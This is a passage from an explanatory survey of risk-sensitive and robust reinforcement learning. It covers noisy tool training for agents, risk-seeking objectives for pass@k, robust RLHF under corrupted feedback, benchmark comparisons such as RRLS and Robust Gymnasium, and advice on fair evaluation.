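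Failure rates of up to 5% hardly changed the final success rate. At 10%, learning was slower and less stable, and the agent did noticeably worse in the test. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having too few successful attempts to learn from.

A 10% failure rate per call is a lot of noise for a task this long. The successful demonstrations that the model imitated before reinforcement learning used 9.2 tool calls on average. At that length, about 38% of attempts would contain at least one failure at a 5% rate, and about 62% at a 10% rate. The harm therefore appeared once most attempts were noisy, which fits NoisyAgent's limit of one half, though one experiment on one model cannot establish a threshold. The study also didn't test the agents on failing tools, so it doesn't show whether training at 5% made the agent more robust.

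### Training for the best of many attempts

Training with noise prepares an agent for things to go wrong. In some tasks, though, occasional success matters more than consistency. For example, if a program can check the answers to a mathematics problem, a user can generate many answers and keep a correct one. Researchers measure success in such tasks with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

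The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so its pass@1 and pass@32 are both 50%. Another solves the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is lower, at 47.5%, but its pass@32 is about 90%, because 32 attempts almost always include a correct answer to the first problem and include one to the second 81% of the time.

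Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary training pushes models towards the first pattern. A pretrained model is already much more likely to produce certain solutions, and maximising the average reward can reinforce that bias instead of leading the model to better solutions. In one of their experiments, GRPO raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average pass@1 across six mathematics benchmarks from 9.9% to 11.8%, but lowered its pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%.

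Their remedy is to apply the entropic objective to each problem with a positive, risk-seeking β. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, the objective is

(1/β) log(1 + p(e^β − 1)).

At β = 2, raising p from 0 to 1/16 adds 0.168, while raising it from 15/16 to 1 adds 0.028. Under the average reward, each improvement adds 0.0625. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves, without changing which answers are good.

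In training, only the advantage changes:

Aᵢ = (1/β) × (exp(βrᵢ) / average of exp(βr) − 1),

where the average is over the group. For 16 attempts, this gives:

| Correct attempts | Average reward: correct / wrong | β = 2: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 / −0.06 | +2.14 / −0.14 |
| 8 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.38 / −0.38 |
| 15 | +0.06 / −0.94 | +0.03 / −0.43 |

The middle column leaves out the division by σ, as Jiang and colleagues do, because that division can bias training. If none of the 16 attempts is correct, all the advantages are zero for any β. Risk-seeking training can therefore make rare successes more common, but the model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

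### How an average can hide the best answer

When rewards can take values between 0 and 1, ordinary training can even make the best answer less likely. Suppose the model gives an answer worth 1 with probability 1%, an answer worth 0.6 with probability 70%, and an answer worth 0 the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.43, so the first two answers are both above average. But the model gives the second answer 70 times as often as the first, so the average update raises it much more. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, this can lower the probability of the best answer. With a learning rate of 1 and an adjustable score for each answer, one ordinary update lowers it from 1% to about 0.95%. With β = 8, one update raises it to about 1.04%.

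Jiang and colleagues prove that when β is large enough, the update always raises the probability of the best answer. In their test with 100 options, the best option had a reward of 1.0, but the model started out strongly preferring one with a reward of 0.6. It stayed with that option when β was below 4 and found the best one when β was at least 4. Above a certain point, increasing β makes each improvement smaller, which slows learning.

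### Gains with one attempt and with many

The main experiments used mathematics competitions and other benchmark problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Risk-seeking GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
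| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

Risk-seeking training raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points without a clear loss of pass@1, which also rose in two of the three cases. Jiang and colleagues recommend β = 2. With larger values, the model solved more of the training problems at least once, but its average reward grew more slowly.

Methods that optimise pass@k directly sometimes did better with many attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, two of them reached a pass@32 of 51.0% and 49.8%, both with a pass@1 of about 26%. According to Jiang and colleagues, such methods often stop learning from a problem once the model solves it often enough, while the entropic objective still makes small updates.

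Risk-seeking training produced more varied answers than GRPO. The resulting model sometimes solved problems that the GRPO model had never solved, but it also occasionally failed on easy problems that the GRPO model always solved. The competition benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems each, so these differences involve few problems.

The method also did not always find solutions that the original model could not. With several hundred attempts per problem, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still did better before training than after either kind of training. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from where these models started.

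A higher pass@32 is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer and wrong attempts do no harm. This is true of solving an equation, where a program can check all 32 solutions, but not of ordering a meal, where every attempt places an order. For agents whose actions have lasting effects, pass@1 and the harm done by the worst attempts matter more.

### Caution based on people's judgements

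Many tasks have no automatic checker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of results, and the program infers a reward that explains their choices. Several researchers have combined this with risk-averse objectives such as CVaR, usually assuming that the comparisons are honest. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies what happens when someone deliberately reverses some of the comparisons.

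Risk aversion makes the agent more sensitive to such tampering. Suppose an assistant gives a harmful answer, with a true reward of −10, in 5% of conversations and a harmless answer, with a reward of 0, in the rest. If reversed comparisons raise the harmful answer's estimated reward to −8, the estimated average changes from −0.5 to −0.4, but CVaR at α = 0.05 changes from −10 to −8, which is 20 times as much. In general, CVaR can give an error up to 1/α times the weight it has in the average.

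In this setting, the agent gets one comparison per episode, between the episode it just completed and a fixed reference episode. An attacker sees the honest result of each comparison and may reverse up to C results over K episodes. A comparison has the most influence when it concerns features that the agent knows little about, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, and it sets the weight before it sees the result. It then picks the policy with the best CVaR under the most favourable reward that is still consistent with the data, which keeps it exploring.

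If the transition probabilities are known, the total loss compared with the best policy grows no faster than

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

up to logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is a lower bound on how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. The first term is the cost of learning from honest but random answers, and the second is the cost of tampering. Going from α = 1 to α = 0.05 multiplies the first by about 4.5 and the second by 20.

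Tampering becomes the larger term once C exceeds √(αK), ignoring constants. With 10,000 comparisons, that threshold is about 100 reversals at α = 1 but only about 22, or 0.2% of the answers, at α = 0.05. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore needs cleaner feedback than one who cares only about the average.

In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted algorithm consistently lost less than the same algorithm without the weights. The designer must supply an upper limit on the number of reversed answers in advance. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it does not directly cover language models whose reward comes from another neural network.

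## Direct comparisons of risk-aware and ordinary training

Most of the studies described so far compare one mechanism with ordinary training or with similar mechanisms. A designer choosing among a risk-averse objective, varied training data and a worst-case model needs results for all three on the same task. Few experiments provide these results, and their rankings sometimes differ.

### A delivery grid with shifting demand

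*Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) compared three mechanisms on a small delivery problem. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid for 200 steps and receives a reward of −1 for every move. Items appear at random and vanish after ten steps. The agent can carry one item at a time and receives a reward of 15 for each one it brings to a fixed target cell. It trains with items that follow one spatial pattern and is tested on that pattern and eleven others.

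The ordinary agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that adds a bonus for varied actions. In this version, the bonus encouraged exploration early on and then dropped to zero. The alternatives were:

- risk aversion, using the entropic objective with β below 0
- altered training data, in which a share of the items appear in uniformly random cells
- entropy regularisation, which keeps the bonus for varied actions until training ends

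The baseline was a greedy rule that heads for the most profitable item within reach, regardless of where items tend to appear. An agent's score under a shift is its gain over this rule, as a percentage of the gain achieved by an ordinary agent trained on the shifted pattern. If the greedy rule earns 100 and the agent trained on the shifted pattern earns 110, an agent that earns 102 scores 20%.

| Training | Score under shifts | On the original pattern |
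|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | 20% | – |
| Risk-averse | up to 53% | better than ordinary SAC |
| Altered data | about 60–80% | better with few random items, then declining |
| Entropy regularisation | up to 60% | declines as the bonus grows |

Training on altered data gave the most robustness, provided at least 40% of the items appeared in random cells. This method requires a simulator that the designer can change and some idea of how demand might shift. The risk-averse agent did better than both the altered-data agent and the ordinary agent on the original pattern. Enders and colleagues attribute its advantage over the ordinary agent to lower variance making learning easier. Noorani and colleagues found a similar result on the cart-pole task.

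Risk aversion has a better weighted average than entropy regularisation if the original pattern gets at least 37% of the weight. Since risk aversion trails by 7 points under shifts, its lead on the original pattern must be about 12 points. Combining the two methods brought no further improvement, and neither did a stronger penalty on large network weights. Training became unstable and performance collapsed when β was too far below zero.

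It is doubtful that aversion to chance in the environment produced these gains. The entropic objective averages exp(β × return) over all possible next states and then takes the logarithm. The agent's recorded experience contains only one next state for each step, so the algorithm uses that one. With a single value x, the logarithm and the exponential cancel:

(1/β) log exp(βx) = x.

For the courier's bridge, the training target is −20 on a clear trip and −100 in a jam. A critic that minimises squared error learns the average over trips, −28, as in ordinary training. The entropic value at β = −0.01 is −31.6. The algorithm does average over the agent's own next actions inside the logarithm, so it mainly avoids the randomness of its own policy. Enders and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased and keep it because it works well in practice.

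### Why a bonus for varied actions adds robustness

The entropy of a policy in a given state is

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

It is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and log n if it chooses evenly among n actions. Suppose the agent makes a single decision and maximises its average reward plus cH(π), where c sets the size of the bonus. This objective is equal to

c log n + min over q: Σₐ π(a) [r(a) − c log(n q(a))],

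where q can be any probability distribution over the actions. The minimum describes an adversary that sees the policy and then changes the rewards. It can lower the reward of an action by up to c log n, but only if it raises the rewards of others. An agent that always takes the same action gives this adversary an easy target.

With c = 5, the courier's best policy takes route B on about 60% of trips and route A on the rest. The adversary can lower this policy's average only to −28.9, compared with −31.5 for a courier that always takes B. When nothing changes, the policy averages −28.8 instead of −28. Randomizing protects the courier here for the same reason that a coin toss protected it when an adversary would close one of two bridges.

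Enders and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Eysenbach and Levine that training with an entropy bonus solves some robust problems. In the grid, the bonus may also help simply because an agent that keeps varying its moves visits more cells, which gives it more relevant experience when the items start to appear elsewhere.

This protection is fairly crude, because the agent hedges without information about which change will come and doesn't adjust when it does. If jams rise to three in ten, the mixed policy averages about −38, which is better than the −44 of always taking the bridge but much worse than the −30 of the back streets.

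### Worst-case values, more data and randomization

A robust agent may do better than an ordinary one only because it trains on more simulated experience, or on a wider variety of it. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) tested both explanations in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*.

The robust agent acts only in the nominal simulator. To update the critic, the program takes a recorded state and action, computes the next state in each of three simulators, and uses the lowest of the three next-state values. Suppose the reward is 1 and the next states are worth 10 in the nominal simulator, 8 in the second and 3 in the third. Without discounting, the ordinary target is 11, the robust target is 4, and the target for a soft-robust agent, which averages the three values, is 8.

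One study compared an ordinary agent with a robust and a soft-robust one, training each five times on nine simulated tasks, for 30,000 episodes per run. On perturbations set aside for testing, the robust agent beat the ordinary one in all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one in eight, but did not outperform the robust agent.

Mankowitz and colleagues checked the effect of training data on two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. Training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes did not improve its performance and sometimes made it worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal simulator. An agent trained with domain randomization on the same three simulators as the robust and soft-robust agents also did clearly worse than they did.

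The soft-robust agent's result is hard to explain. Mankowitz and colleagues argue that their agents train against an adversary while randomization only adds variety. But the soft-robust agent, like the randomized one, takes a plain average over the simulators, so some other difference must matter. One possibility is that the randomized agent collected its experience in all three simulators and had no memory to help it tell them apart.

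The robust agent kept its advantage as the perturbations grew. In the pendulum task, the simulators used arm lengths of 1.0 to 1.2 metres, and the tests went up to 1.5 metres. The soft-robust agent lost more performance than the robust one at the larger lengths, though both were competitive with the ordinary agent in the nominal environment. In the cart task, the robust agent did worse when one of the simulators used a pole length of 3.5 metres, far beyond the test lengths of 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Overly wide randomization ranges hurt the walking robot in a similar way.

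The set-up favoured the robust agents, because the nominal simulator always had the smallest value of the parameter. In the cart task, the ordinary agent learned with a pole of 0.5 metres and was tested on poles at least four times as long, while the robust agent's critic had used lengths of 1.9 and 2.1 metres. When the nominal simulator had the middle or largest value instead, all three agents performed about equally on this task. On the pendulum, the robust agent still did clearly better when the nominal simulator had the middle value.

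### What the benchmark suites show

Research groups usually test on different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Benchmark suites provide shared tasks and perturbations. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) offers six simulated-robot tasks in which up to three masses or friction coefficients change. These vary over wide ranges. For instance, the hopper's friction runs from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 1.

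They compared five methods on five tasks, with ten training runs of 5 million steps each, and tested the policies on a regular grid of parameter values. All the methods used TD3 as their underlying algorithm. One of them, M2TD3, gives the critic the simulator's parameters as an extra input, so that an adversary can search for the parameters with the lowest predicted return. In another, NR-MDP, the adversary mixes its own action into the agent's. The scores below are averages over the tasks, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

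| Method | Worst case | Average over the grid | Tasks with a better worst case than TD3 | Tasks with a better average than TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 | 5 | 5 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | 5 | 2 |
| Ordinary TD3 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 1 |

M2TD3, which optimises the worst case, had the best worst case on four of the five tasks, and domain randomization, which optimises the average, had the best average on all five. Domain randomization also improved the worst case by about half as much as M2TD3 did. RARL improved the worst case but lowered the average on most tasks. NR-MDP may have scored poorly because it was trained with disturbed actions, while the tests changed masses and friction.

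These differences are less certain than they look in the table. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of 3.3, and randomization's was 0.04 with a spread of 4.1. Zouitine and colleagues warn that in many of the environments the variance is too high to draw statistical conclusions.

RARL's ranking also differs between papers. In the *RRLS* comparison, RARL had a better worst case than randomization on an ant-like robot with three changed masses (0.44 against 0.06). In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024), RARL's worst case was much lower than randomization's on the ant task of the same name (−2.38 against −0.32, on a different scale). The second comparison built RARL on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, and randomization on TD3, so part of the gap may come from the underlying algorithms. IWOCS, the method proposed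 in that paper, had a worst case about six times as high as M2TD3's on one hopper task, but did far worse than M2TD3 on an ant with two changed masses.

The *RRLS* scores are the worst case and the average over a grid, so they don't show which method performs best in the nominal environment. For the hopper, the grid doesn't contain the nominal robot, because the listed nominal torso mass is 3.53 and the range stops at 3.0.

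*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader suite, with over 60 tasks that include robot arms, safety constraints and teams of agents. It can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or adversarial, and can apply throughout training or only during testing. In one version, a language model reads the task and the current state and supplies a false observation. These false observations lowered PPO's return more than uniform noise did.

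Gu and colleagues tested different kinds of method on different tasks, so their experiments don't produce an overall ranking. PPO's performance on the running cheetah fell quickly as random noise increased, especially when training had included no noise. On two robot-arm tasks, a robust version of SAC that generates extra training data held up better than two other robust methods, but was less efficient to train. A safety-constrained method called PCRPO did better on a walker when trained with noise than without it. Noise therefore doesn't always reduce performance, but a result from one method on one robot is weak evidence for a general benefit.

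### How comparisons mislead

An ordinary agent trained without perturbations is a weak baseline for testing a robust objective, because a robust agent may outperform it simply by having information about what could change. The domain-randomized agent in the 2019 study by Mankowitz and colleagues is a better baseline because it has the same information. The agents should also use the same underlying algorithm and receive the same amount of data and tuning.

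Tests can resemble training too closely. The cart-pole tests in that study included a length of 2.0 metres, between the training lengths of 1.9 and 2.1, and every length in the larger cart-pole test lay inside the training range. In *RRLS*, randomization and M2TD3 train on the same ranges that the grid covers. Such tests show only whether a method copes with changes its designer expected. The same concern applies to the language-model agents that trained on noise, since their tests used the same broad kinds of noise.

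Choosing settings by their test scores inflates the result. Suppose a setting has no effect, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If someone tries ten values and reports the best, the expected gain is about 7.7 points. The 53% in the delivery grid is the best result over several values of β, and the designer would have needed data from the shifted patterns to know which value to pick. The same applies to the 60% for entropy regularisation, so comparing the two figures is fairer than taking either one alone.

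A few training runs are not enough to show how often training fails. If one run in five fails, three runs will include no failure 51% of the time, and ten runs will include none 11% of the time. Enders and colleagues trained each agent three times and tested the run with the best validation reward. At the same failure rate, the best of three would be a failure less than 1% of the time. Choosing the best run is reasonable for someone who can also train three agents and check them, but the result is little guide to how often a single run fails. Testing one policy for thousands of episodes doesn't measure this either, because the episodes all come from the same run.

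Worst-case scores are biased downward when each environment's average is estimated from only a few episodes. Suppose an agent's true average is 1,000 in each of 100 environments, with a standard deviation of 300 per episode. With five episodes in each environment, the lowest of the 100 measured averages will be around 660. An agent with steadier returns would get a higher worst-case score even if its true averages were slightly lower. Scoring the agent on new episodes in the environment that came out worst removes this bias.

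An agent can have a high average score even if it fails completely in some environments. An agent that scores 1,200 in nine environments and zero in the tenth averages 1,080, which is higher than the average of an agent that scores 1,000 in all ten. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that a non-robust agent had a good average return on simulated robots but an extreme drop in the worst case.

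Agents' scores against their own adversaries are not comparable, because each agent faces a different opponent. On the running cheetah task, NR-MDP scored 10,990 against its adversary and RARL scored −74 against its own. But when Zouitine and colleagues tested both on the same grid of mass and friction values, RARL had the better worst-case score.

### What a fair test reports

- Nominal performance, the average and the worst result over the changed environments, and the lower tail at a stated level, each as a separate figure.
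- An ordinary baseline and a domain-randomized one, both with the same underlying algorithm, data and tuning effort as the new method.
- The exact training and test ranges, with separate results for changes inside the training range, beyond it, and of a kind that training never included.
- How the researchers chose the settings without using the test environments, and the scores for all the settings they tried.
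- The result of every training run, including the failures.
- The number of episodes behind each tail or worst-case figure, with new episodes for the environment that came out worst.
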